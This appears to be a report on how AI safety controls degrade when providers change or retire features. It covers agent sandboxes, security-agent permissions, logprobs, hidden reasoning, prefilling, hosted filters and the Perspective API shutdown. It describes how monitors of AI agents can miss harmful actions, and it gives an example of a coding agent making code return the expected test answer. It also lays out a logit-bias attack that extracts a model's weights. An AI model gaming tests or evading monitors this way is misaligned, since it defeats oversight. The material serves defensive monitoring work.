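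Schwarze considered that confusing, because people who noticed Mac-specific security code might assume it protected them and not realize that the build disables it on current Macs. Schwarze deleted the code to avoid giving them "a false sense of security".

On macOS 27 the deletion makes no difference to mandoc's protection, since the sandbox would have been missing anyway. But on older systems such as macOS 26, where the profile still works, new builds of mandoc will also lose their sandbox. Tucker's patch, by contrast, keeps OpenSSH's sandbox wherever the SDK still has the profile. Schwarze regards OpenSSH as much more critical to security than mandoc, so it makes sense that mandoc's maintainer gave up some protection for clarity and OpenSSH's developers did not.

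According to Schwarze, who maintains mandoc, Apple made it the default manual-page formatter in October 2022 and later removed the sandbox interface that mandoc used. Schwarze says Apple didn't contact him about the removal, unless he missed a message. A control's developer therefore can't count on a personal warning from the owner of a feature, even if that owner ships the developer's software.

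### A permission that looked valid

During the macOS 27 betas, some security programs appeared to have a permission that did not work. Companies install these programs, called security agents whether or not they use AI, on employees' computers to watch for attacks. Some require Accessibility permission, which is meant for assistive technology and lets a program read and operate other apps. A monitor that follows what an AI agent does on screen could need it too.

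Before macOS 27, a company's IT department could grant this permission remotely, without any action by the employee, through a configuration profile (a settings file unrelated to sandbox profiles). Apple deprecated this method in macOS 26.2 and removed it in macOS 27, according to its *WWDC26 app management updates*. The replacement is a prompt that appears when the app first opens. It shows the organisation's name and its reasons, with the Allow button preselected. An employee who chooses "Not Now" gets the standard separate prompts instead.

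In the Apple developer forum thread *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, the agent's maker asked how it was supposed to work if employees could refuse it Accessibility access. Another team pointed out that its own program runs in the background without windows and so has no natural moment to show a prompt. Quinn, the Apple support engineer who had explained the deprecation of `sandbox-exec`, replied that the change was deliberate and seemed to have broken several established ways of managing devices.

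Developers then reported conflicting results as the betas changed:

1. In the early betas, macOS stripped the Accessibility entry out of the configuration profile, so an administrator could see that it was missing.
2. In beta 5, one team found that the profile installed cleanly and looked valid, but macOS ignored the Accessibility entry. Other permissions in the same profile still took effect. An audit would have listed the profile as complete and active.
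3. Another team tested beta 5 on a factory-reset Mac with its unchanged macOS 26 profile, and the permission worked. But the user could now switch it off, and switching it back on did not restore it. The program's own check reported that it had permission, while its requests for information silently failed.
4. In beta 6, Apple renamed the permission "Device Control and Data Access". A developer found that the old profile worked, although the switch in the settings appeared to be off. An attempt to monitor input across the whole system brought up a new prompt.
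5. The same developer then added a second permission, `PostEvent`, to the profile. The prompt no longer appeared, the settings showed that a profile had configured the entry, and switching the permission off and on worked properly. The forum marks this as the accepted answer, and another participant got the same result.

Both beta 5 reports could be right, since the teams may have started from machines in different states. Quinn said that beta 5 had brought significant changes, that beta 6 fixed important bugs in them, and that Apple was still working on others, so these results are weak evidence about the finished system. But they show that a control can be lost and still pass the two checks an organisation is most likely to make, an audit of its settings and the program's own report of its status. Somebody had to try using the permission to detect either fault.

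When a developer complained that users could turn the permission off, Quinn answered, "We really want the user to be in control here." Apple has good reason to be cautious. According to its own description, quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), an app with this access can send email, monitor the keyboard and record the screen. But a company may install a security agent partly to protect itself from users' mistakes or misconduct, and the agent can't do that reliably if users can turn off its permission.

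Apple kept changing the permission after the release. Hackett reports that Apple is splitting macOS 27.2's single "Device Control and Data Access" switch in two in macOS 27.3. "Accessibility" will be only for assistive technology, and developers will have to apply for it. "System & App Protection Override" will cover other programs that control apps, and users will be able to let a program control Mail, for example, but not Messages. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) links the split to concern about AI agents. The same change can restrict an AI agent and hinder a program that monitors one.

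The `PostEvent` workaround may not last. Nobody in the thread mentions a version later than beta 6, and Apple says in its guidance that the underlying method is gone. Security agents are not assistive technology, so they will probably have to move to the new override category in macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026) tried that category in a beta and found it confusing (*System & App Protection Override*). Apple had promised a list of apps to choose from, but Tsai had to add each one by hand, and Apple still stated on the Accessibility page that apps could control others "as if they were you".

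### When a coding agent's sandbox cannot start

Many sandboxes for coding agents fail closed by default, because the tool that sets the limits also starts the command. If `sandbox-exec` disappeared from a Mac, for example, Codex's usual way of launching a sandboxed command would fail. An agent can fail open only if it has another way to run the command.

Claude Code has one, and uses it by default if a dependency is missing or the platform is unsupported, as Anthropic explains in its documentation. For organisations that require sandboxing, Anthropic recommends `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit at startup instead, together with two other settings:

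```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The first setting turns the sandbox on. The last stops the model from rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox. This last setting applies only while the sandbox is running, so an organisation that left out `failIfUnavailable` could believe it had the strictest mode while a laptop without bubblewrap ran every command unsandboxed. Administrators can apply all three to every developer in the organisation through managed settings.

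With `failIfUnavailable` set, Claude Code will not start on native Windows, where it has no sandbox. The setting also deals only with a sandbox that cannot start. If an update to macOS changed the meaning of a profile rule, the sandbox could start normally but enforce less than before, and only a test of what it blocks would reveal the change.

Smaller features within Claude Code differ in whether they block or allow access when they fail. On Linux, Claude Code can mask a credential file so that sandboxed commands read a placeholder instead of a secret such as an access token. If the file is too large to mask safely, Claude Code blocks access to it. But if the user has supplied a pattern for finding the secret and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code lets commands read the real file by default. Anthropic's reason is that some credentials may legitimately be absent. The default becomes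 risky when someone else controls the file's format. If GitHub changed how its command-line tool stores access tokens, an old pattern could miss the token and leave it readable.

Codex appears to lean further towards failing closed. Because it asks for approval before running a command outside its sandbox, a broken sandbox should lead to failed commands and requests for approval. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a third-party blog post, reports that until version 0.150.0, Codex on Linux and Windows allowed access to a file when it could not work out whether its rules permitted that access. It now blocks access in such cases, as it already did on a Mac. The post warrants some caution because it describes the Linux sandbox as relying on Landlock, which OpenAI had replaced with bubblewrap by version 0.115.

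The same post describes OpenAI withdrawing one of its own controls, a Codex approval policy called `untrusted`. The policy required the user's approval before every command that would change something. OpenAI removed it in version 0.149.0 on 20 August 2026, and sessions that still request it now stop with an error. The suggested replacement, `on-request`, requires approval only for actions that go beyond the agent's sandbox. A team can clear the error by changing one word in a settings file, but unless it also writes new rules, it loses the human check on changes inside the project.

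### Failing open or closed after an update

Suppose 40 developers use Claude Code with its sandbox on Linux laptops, and a system upgrade over the weekend removes bubblewrap. The invented figures below show what the choice depends on.

If Claude Code fails open, everyone works normally on Monday, but without the sandbox. Suppose each developer's agent runs 60 commands a day, and one in 100,000 does damage the sandbox would have prevented, at an average cost of $50,000. The expected damage is then $30 per developer per day. If Claude Code fails closed, no agent starts, and the IT department hears about it within minutes. Suppose reinstalling bubblewrap takes half a day, and each developer loses $200 worth of work in that time.

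| | Fails open | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 10 working days | A few minutes |
| Time to repair | Half a day | Half a day |
| Cost per developer | 10.5 × $30 = $315 | $200 |
| Cost for the team | $12,600 | $8,000 |

Failing closed is cheaper here because nobody noticed the missing sandbox for two weeks. The two options would cost the same if the team noticed after about six working days. If an alert reached the IT department on Monday morning and somebody acted on it, failing open would cost only $15 per developer, or $600 in total. Team size doesn't affect which option is cheaper, because both costs rise in proportion to it.

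The result depends heavily on the damage estimate, which is the hardest number to know. If the agents can reach customer data and the average incident costs $1 million, the expected damage rises to $600 per developer per day. Running without a sandbox even for the half day of repairs would then cost $300 per developer, more than stopping work. A company that can't put a plausible limit on the damage should fail closed.

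Developers may also undo the decision to fail closed. Suppose that on Monday morning 10 of the 40 remove `failIfUnavailable` to get back to work, and nobody restores it or repairs their sandboxes. The company saves $2,000 in lost work but takes on $300 a day in expected damage. After 22 working days, failing closed has cost as much as failing open would have. Managed settings help prevent this because they take the decision away from individual developers.

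The effect of losing the sandbox also depends on how people supervise their agents. Claude Code can skip approval prompts for commands that run inside the sandbox, but other commands go through its normal permission checks. A developer who approves actions by hand should see more prompts when the sandbox is missing, and can still refuse a dangerous command. When an agent works overnight in `bypassPermissions` mode, nobody is there to refuse one, so `failIfUnavailable` matters most in that case.

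## What can a model or cloud provider take away from filters and monitors?

A developer whose sandbox depends on macOS can put off a risky upgrade, but customers of a hosted model can't, because the provider runs the model and decides when it changes. Filters and monitors also tend to need more than the model itself. They may read its probabilities or its reasoning, set the opening words of its replies, or rely on one exact version.

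Providers seldom remove a feature that filters or monitors depend on from a model that customers already use. They usually leave it out of new models and retire the old ones later. A monitor can therefore keep using the feature for a year or more after newer models drop it, until the provider shuts down the old model.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs. Suppose a guard model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a message is harmful. If "yes" has a logprob of −0.05 for one message and −0.60 for another, its probabilities are 95% and 55%. The answer may be "yes" both times, but the operator can use the logprobs to block the first message and send the second to a person for review.

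Logprobs also contain information about the model that produced them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this information to copy one layer of a commercial model. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a large matrix to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. For example, one version of Meta's LLaMA has 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 4,096, so its 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. If an attacker collects the scores for thousands of random prompts, every set after the 4,096th will be a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can therefore find *h* by counting the independent sets, then use further algebra to recover the matrix, apart from a change of coordinates.

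Commercial APIs show logprobs for only a few top tokens, but many also offered "logit bias", a setting that raises or lowers a token's score. An attacker could add a bias *B* to an obscure token *i*, which pushes it into the visible list, and compare it with a reference token already there:

*z*(*i*) − *z*(ref) = log *p*(*i*) − log *p*(ref) − *B*

Here *z* is the raw score without the bias and *p* is the probability the API returns. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives the full set of scores.

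With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole matrix from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for a single stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the others. Still, the attack reveals exact parameters of a secret model, so a provider has good reason to act before somebody improves the method.

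Some defences against the attack would harm filters more than others. Adding noise to the scores would make them less precise, and a guard model's operator relies on them. Refusing requests that combine logit bias with logprobs would make the attack about ten times more expensive without affecting most guard models, whose operators only read the probabilities.

Filters lost more features when providers moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's API rejects requests for logprobs from many of these models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error a developer received, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In 2025, Microsoft listed logprobs, logit bias and several other settings as unsupported for reasoning models on Azure. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used logprobs for confidence scores had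 to remove the logprobs when moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

Two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, can return logprobs if the customer turns reasoning off. But the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports getting an empty list when the request also required a fixed answer format. A classifier often needs both logprobs and a fixed format, because another program has to read its verdict.

OpenAI's error message gives no reason for the restriction. Fear of copying may be part of the reason, but logprobs are also less useful after reasoning. By the time the model writes "yes", its reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the probability of "yes" may be close to 100% even if a second attempt would have ended in "no".

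OpenAI will shut down its older models that do not reason, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, in its API on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna instead. A team whose filter reads logprobs from any of the older models should check before then whether Luna returns logprobs for the exact kind of request the filter makes.

If logprobs are unavailable, a team can ask the model many times whether a message is harmful and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. This costs far more and gives a coarser score. With 20 attempts, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 11 percentage points, and a message the model would call harmful 3% of the time has a 54% chance of getting no "yes" answers.

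### Visible reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which a monitor can check for problems before the model acts. If a coding agent can't find a bug and decides to make the function return whatever answer the test expects, the finished code may look ordinary, but the reasoning would plainly show the intention.

In late 2026 none of the three largest providers returns the full reasoning through its API.

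| Provider | Full reasoning | Summary of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Removed from the API by early 2025 | On request |
| OpenAI | Not offered | On request; some organisations must first verify themselves |
| Anthropic | Not offered since the Claude 4 models of 2025 | On request for newer models |

Google withdrew access to Gemini's raw reasoning in two steps. In the 2025 forum thread *Massive Regression*, Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, explained that Google had removed it from the API months earlier. It stayed in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, until Google replaced it with summaries. The API got summaries too, which gave software that called it some view of the reasoning after months with none. Kilpatrick said Google hid the reasoning in the consumer app because very few people read it, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini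 transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. He agreed that developers had a good case for raw reasoning, and could imagine it becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems". But in June 2026, Google's *Gemini thinking* still described summaries as the only readable form of reasoning in the API.

OpenAI has kept raw reasoning out of its API. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for the hidden tokens and can ask for a summary.

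Anthropic made the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible in early 2025, then introduced summaries with Claude 4 a few months later. It retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. That was the last Claude model on Anthropic's API with fully visible reasoning.

Summaries preserve the main ideas, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, but a different model writes them, so a monitor that looks for rare details could miss them. For example, "Adjusting the function so that the test passes" would be a fair summary of the cheating agent's reasoning above, but it would not alarm anyone. Anthropic may also refuse a request that tries to get the reasoning into the reply itself, so prompting the model to write out all its thoughts first is not a reliable workaround.

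Newer Claude models, starting with Opus 4.7, leave out even the summary unless the customer asks for it. A team that moved its monitor from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 by changing only the model's name would receive reasoning blocks with no text. The text can also be missing because the model skipped reasoning on an easy request, because Anthropic redacted it for safety, or because the API silently turned reasoning off after settings changed partway through a task. The request succeeds in all of these cases, and a monitor that searches the empty text for warning signs will find none. The monitor should therefore treat missing reasoning as a fault whenever reasoning was expected.

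Customers of OpenAI and Google have reported similar gaps:

- JD42, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, found that one of OpenAI's summary settings had started returning nothing. A reply in the thread pointed out that OpenAI's own documentation was inconsistent about the setting.
- A reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* calls occasional empty summaries expected, particularly when the request gives the model tools. Agents nearly always have tools, so their monitors would suffer most.
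- In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer stopped getting summaries from Gemini 3 Pro Preview through one type of call but still got them through another.

These are individual reports, and some may be bugs that the provider later fixed. For a monitor, the effect is the same until then.

### Why providers hide reasoning

Anthropic's main reason is distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's output. Reasoning is especially valuable for this because it shows how the stronger model reached its answers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the resulting models can gain the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

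This is a strong argument on safety as well as commercial grounds. A filter on Claude does nothing about a copy that somebody else runs without filters. But monitors need the same text that copiers do, and it's hard to distinguish the two through an API. Providers could give vetted customers the full reasoning, but Anthropic's API has no setting for this. Anthropic's article gives no figures for how much copying its restrictions have prevented, so outsiders can't weigh that benefit against what monitors have lost.

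Encrypting the reasoning did not fully protect it. Customers send the encrypted blocks back with each new message so that the model can continue its work. A customer could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it by editing the conversation before a block. Anthropic now checks for such edits and returns an error if it finds one. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

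Some safety tools edit conversations. A filter may delete a malicious instruction that an agent picked up from a web page, or a monitor may remove an agent's access to the command line after a suspicious action. Either edit can now cause an error. Anthropic accepts that such edits have legitimate uses and offers ways to add reminders or change tools without rewriting earlier messages. A tool that must rewrite them can have the affected reasoning removed, and the model then continues without it.

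On several of these models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use that block. Anthropic again has a sensible reason for this, since a leaked transcript could otherwise expose private information. But an outside auditor who replays a customer's transcript from a separate account will test the model without its earlier reasoning, and the model may behave differently as a result.

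OpenAI also changed how its API preserves reasoning in edited conversations when it released GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

### The start of a reply and the choice of words

Some controls worked by writing the first few words of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it in 2025 for skipping introductions and enforcing formats. A filter could begin the reply with "Verdict:" so the next word had to be the label. A safety tester could begin it with "Sure, here are the steps" to see whether the model would go on to help with something dangerous.

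Anthropic dropped prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and later models reject it too. Prefilling let users write the opening words of the model's reply. Removing it improves safety because attackers used the same opening words as testers, but testers can no longer measure how the model behaves once a harmful reply has begun.

Software can also prefill by accident. In *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity described sessions with Claude that failed because of a prefilled message. The user suspected that Antigravity had put one of the model's own messages last in the conversation. The sessions ran normally for several turns before failing, so a short test of the new model would not have revealed the problem.

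Anthropic next removed another way to control the form of an answer. Before Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, a customer could force a model to call a particular tool, such as one named `report_verdict`. Fable 5.1 and the main models released since then reject such requests. Anthropic recommends structured outputs instead, which hold the reply to a fixed format. They are a good replacement for most filters, though someone has to rewrite the code and repeat the tests.

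Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. People who use a model as a judge often set it to zero so that the same transcript gets the same verdict, although even zero does not guarantee this. Claude models since Opus 4.7 reject any temperature other than the default, and from API version 2026-10-21 Anthropic rejects the setting entirely on every model. OpenAI's early GPT-5 models accepted only the default of 1, as an error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows.

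Without this setting, a judge's verdicts on borderline transcripts vary more between runs. The operator can take the majority of five runs, but this costs five times as much and helps least on borderline transcripts, where the operator most needs a stable answer. If the judge flags a transcript 60% of the time, two single runs will disagree 48% of the time, and two five-run majorities will still disagree 43% of the time. For a transcript that the judge flags 90% of the time, the same method cuts disagreement from 18% to under 2%.

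### Fixed versions and their retirement

Version pinning protects a monitor from all these changes until the provider retires the version. Suppose a team pinned a judge to Claude Opus 4.1, with a prefilled opening and a temperature of zero. On 5 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 5 August and recommended Opus 4.8 as the replacement, which allows neither. The team would have had 61 days to redesign and test the judge. Claude models since Opus 4.7 also split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, so reading long transcripts costs more at the same price per token.

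While customers were preparing for the retirement, Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, and by the retirement date it was recommending that model instead of Opus 4.8. Teams that had already tested Opus 4.8 could still use it, but Anthropic would probably retire it sooner than Opus 5.

Guard models that customers have trained on OpenAI's platform are harder to replace because OpenAI is also ending new training. A guard based on GPT-4.1 mini will stop working when its base model shuts down on 14 January 2027, eight days after new training ends, so a team that waits for the shutdown will be too late to train a successor there. On its retirement page, Microsoft gives a separate schedule for versions that customers have trained on Azure and warns that some models will be retired without a deprecation period first.

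OpenAI's decision to close its Evals platform on 30 November 2026 affected model judges too, because the platform included "graders" that scored other models' answers. OpenAI was also due to close its service for storing reusable prompts that day, so a team that had kept its judge's instructions there had to copy them into its own software.

Providers have ordinary reasons to retire models. OpenAI cited reliability and a simpler choice of models in its email about its 2026 shutdowns, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*. Each old model also occupies expensive hardware. But safety researchers may need an old model to repeat an experiment, and Anthropic lets them apply for continued access to retired models. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some customers after a shutdown. A small company can't count on either arrangement.

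### Hosted filters

A hosted filter is easier to use than a guard model because the provider has already chosen the model, the instructions and the categories of harm. This also means the customer can keep less of the filter as it was when the provider changes something.

Even when a provider replaces a filter it withdraws, the categories and scoring can change, as they did with Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. Microsoft deprecated the service in February 2024 and set its retirement for early 2027. Content Moderator scores text from 0 to 1 in three categories: sexually explicit, sexually suggestive and offensive. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, uses severity levels in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Old thresholds do not carry over, so customers have to run a sample of their own content through both services and set new thresholds while both are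 still available.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works with models on Amazon's cloud and can also check text from models elsewhere. A customer chooses how strictly it should block each kind of harm and can save those settings as a numbered version. Saving a version fixes the settings but doesn't necessarily fix the classifiers Amazon runs behind them, so a customer who needs stable results should still test for changes.

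OpenAI's moderation endpoint lets customers pin a dated model or use an alias that points to the latest one. Once OpenAI upgrades the model behind the alias, customers who use the alias are running a different filter from the one they tested. If the old version is also unavailable under a dated name, they can't compare the two.

An alias suits a small website that would otherwise forget to update its filter. An organisation that has promised a certain rate of missed content is better off with the dated name, provided someone watches for the shutdown. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI added `omni-moderation-csam-latest` to the endpoint. Judging by its name, this is an alias for a filter that detects child sexual abuse material, where missed cases are especially serious.

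Google's Perspective API has no successor at all.

### When the model behind a threshold changes

As an invented example, suppose a monitor gives each of an agent's actions a danger score from 0 to 100 and alerts a person when the score is 45 or above. In a month it scores 100,000 harmless actions and 200 harmful ones. With the old model, harmless actions score 20 on average and harmful ones 65. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

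The provider then replaces the model with one that separates the two groups better but gives lower scores. Harmless actions now average 10 and harmful ones 50, with a standard deviation of 8.

| | Old model, threshold 45 | New model, threshold 45 | New model, threshold 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed, out of 200 | 5 | 53 | 5 |
| False alarms, out of 100,000 | 621 | 1 | 135 |
| Total alarms | 816 | 148 | 330 |

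The new model is better, but with the old threshold the monitor misses more than ten times as many harmful actions. Once the team lowers the threshold to 34, the monitor catches as many as before with less than a quarter of the false alarms.

The people who check the alarms might welcome the change at first, because they now check 148 a month, nearly all of them real, instead of 816, most of them false. They would not see the 53 missed actions on their screens. If the new model had instead scored everything higher, with averages of 32 and 72, the monitor would have missed almost nothing but raised about 5,200 false alarms, and someone would have complained on the first day. A replacement that makes a monitor too lenient is therefore likely to last longer than one that makes it too strict.

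If the team had saved 100 known harmful actions, testing both models on them would have revealed the problem quickly. The old model would have missed about 2 and the new one about 27. Choosing the new threshold takes more data, because a monitor that misses 2 out of 100 examples could have a true miss rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic trained a stricter safety classifier to replace the existing one before restoring access to Claude Fable 5. The new classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already chosen to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

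That choice could affect a company that uses Fable 5 to monitor another AI system. Transcripts of an agent attempting a cyberattack look like requests for help with one, so the classifier may block the cases the monitor most needs to judge. The API then returns a refusal instead of a verdict, and a program that raises an alarm only when it finds the word "harmful" would let the action through. Anthropic offers an optional setting that sends refused requests to another model, but that model will need its own threshold.

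### Losing access to a working feature

Sometimes a provider keeps a feature running but stops one customer from using it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had been selling to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, while other customers could still use the same models. OpenAI was reportedly about to acquire Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice.

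Windsurf made coding tools, but a company that sold a Claude-based monitor could be in the same position after a takeover. It would get no warning from the provider's deprecation page, and pinning a version would not help. The risk depends on things such as who owns the company, where its staff are and whether it competes with the provider. Automated abuse checks add to the risk, because a safety tester who sends thousands of strange prompts from a new account could look much like somebody trying to copy the model.

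Buying the same model through a second supplier helps in a dispute between one customer and one provider, but not when the model itself is unavailable. Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity from other companies, though not enough for all its users. When Fable 5 was suspended, customers also lost access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms, it was still working to restore access through those three.

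## What does the closure of Perspective API cost those who relied on it?

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on social problems. Software sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave the discussion. The service also scores other qualities, such as insults, threats and profanity. A newspaper can use the scores to publish harmless comments at once and send the rest to a moderator.

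Publishers adopted Perspective quickly. Google released it in 2017, and that June The New York Times announced that the tool would let it open comments on most of its articles by the end of the year, according to OODA Loop. By 2021 Jigsaw was handling about 500 million Perspective requests a day.

Researchers adopted Perspective for similar reasons. It was free, fast and easy to use, and its links to Google and The New York Times made it look reputable. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) points out that the alternative, paying people to read large amounts of toxic text, is expensive and can harm their mental health. Perspective became a standard way to measure the toxicity of language models' output, and some developers also used it to clean their training data.

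### A year's notice

Perspective will stay in service until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind, and because its mission is moving on to new challenges. It offers no direct help with migration, though it mentions that Perspective has inspired various other tools.

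Jigsaw's email to users was public by 8 January 2026, so users had at least 357 days' notice of the closure, nearly twice what OpenAI gave for its old moderation models. But Jigsaw accepted requests for access and for larger quotas only until February, so anyone who had never used Perspective had about a month to request access.

Jigsaw's point about demand is plausible for publishers, because a general language model can now judge a comment against a website's own rules. On the support page *Google Perspective API*, staff at the forum software company Discourse advised users of its Perspective plugin to switch to its AI plugin. A forum that switches has to choose new thresholds, but it can judge the new filter by whether its moderators agree with its decisions.

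The closure creates a harder problem for researchers, because even a better tool can't replace Perspective API for someone who needs scores from the same tool to tell whether language models have become less toxic since 2021.

### What researchers used it for

In 2026 a team of academics surveyed the papers that had used Perspective. They searched three databases and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they looked for the full text of 454 papers, obtained 397 and judged that 229 had used Perspective. Most of the others had used datasets that Jigsaw published for competitions, but not Perspective itself. The team found 12 more papers by tracing datasets to their origins, which brought the total to 241.

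Of these papers, 18 studied Perspective itself. The other 223 used it as a tool:

| Use | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, against which researchers compared their own classifiers | 83 | 37% |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 | 27% |
| Social science, such as measuring hostility in online debate | 50 | 22% |
| Filtering of training data | 29 | 13% |

One member of the team sorted the papers by hand, and a language model checked the results. The two agreed 97% of the time on whether a paper had used Perspective but only 80% on how, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown by type of use. The true total is probably higher, because the team couldn't obtain 57 of the papers. If those used Perspective as often as the ones it read, they would add about 33.

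These counts also leave out companies that used Perspective and never published a paper about it.

### Filtering and grading with the same tool

A developer who filters training data with Perspective scores each document and drops those above a chosen threshold. Google and DeepMind have both reported doing this. Perspective too often flags harmless text that is in African-American English, discusses LGBTQ people or contains slurs that a group has reclaimed. The filter then removes too much of this text, and the model may learn less about how these groups write.

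If the developer then grades the finished model with Perspective, the test can't reveal the loss. Suppose two models write only harmless text. One writes a tenth of its replies in a dialect that the scorer wrongly flags as toxic 30% of the time, compared with 2% for other text. The other model never uses the dialect. The scorer will flag 4.8% of the first model's replies and 2% of the second's, so the second model will appear less than half as toxic.

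Both steps also miss the opposite error, in which Perspective gives abusive text a low score. Sayan Ghosh and colleagues reported in 2021 that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter would leave the Hindi insult in the training data, and if the model later repeated it, the test would count the reply as harmless.

Some researchers built new tools with the same circularity. They trained classifiers or detoxification methods using Perspective's scores as labels, then judged the results by Perspective's scores. A classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes would do well in such a test. The survey team acknowledges that its evidence for this circularity is qualitative, and it has not measured how much error the practice added to any model.

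### How silent retraining changed the results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, gave users no version numbers and warned that it couldn't announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of the retraining by rescoring old text.

They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. It contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening, called a prompt, and a continuation. A tester gives a language model the prompt and uses Perspective to score what the model writes next. Gehman's team chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, using Perspective's scores at the time.

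Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same text to Perspective in February 2023, so any difference in the scores came from the scorer. The number of sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228. The number of prompts counted as toxic (scores above 0.5) had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% fall, but its counts give 46%. This is a net figure, because about 10,000 prompts stopped counting as toxic while 232 started to.

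Many of these changes corrected obvious mistakes. An earlier version of Pozzobon and colleagues' paper lists the prompts whose scores changed most. Scores fell from 0.87 to 0.01 for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang, and from 0.84 to 0.11 for one that began by calling arthropods invertebrate animals. They rose sharply for several vulgar phrases with unusual spellings. These are extreme cases, but they suggest that Jigsaw was improving the scorer. The harm came when people compared new scores with old ones without knowing that the scorer had changed.

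UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published average toxicity of 33.2% for the worst of 25 replies to each prompt. A few months later, Perspective scored the same replies at 23.6%, and the researchers who rescored them found no announcement that explained the difference. If another team had then tested a rival method, got 26% and compared it with UDDIA's published figure, the rival would have seemed clearly better even though it was slightly worse.

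Researchers also often mixed old and new scores within a single test, scoring their model's replies with the current version but keeping the 2020 scores for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than when both sets of scores were new. This is probably because the "toxic" prompts still included thousands that the current version scored as harmless, and harmless prompts tend to produce milder replies.

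### Changed rankings in HELM

Silent retraining also affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranks language models and adds new ones over time. HELM scored each model's replies when it added the model and kept those scores, so different versions of Perspective could have scored models added at different times.

In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the replies of all 37 models. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of replies that count as toxic, 13 models got a different result and 24 changed rank. In the ranking from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and an Anthropic model dropped five places.

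The number of changes in rank makes the problem look somewhat larger than it was, because many models had nearly equal scores and a tiny change could move several of them. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, for example, fell three places while its score stayed at 10.1%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so a developer choosing among the top ten would have made much the same decision with either set of scores. But a developer comparing two models in the middle of the table could easily have picked the wrong one.

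Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the maintainers of a benchmark like HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the maintainers should rescore every older model. Pozzobon and colleagues also advise researchers to publish their models' outputs, record the date of scoring and always rescore outputs from earlier work before comparing them with their own.

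### What nobody can recheck after the closure

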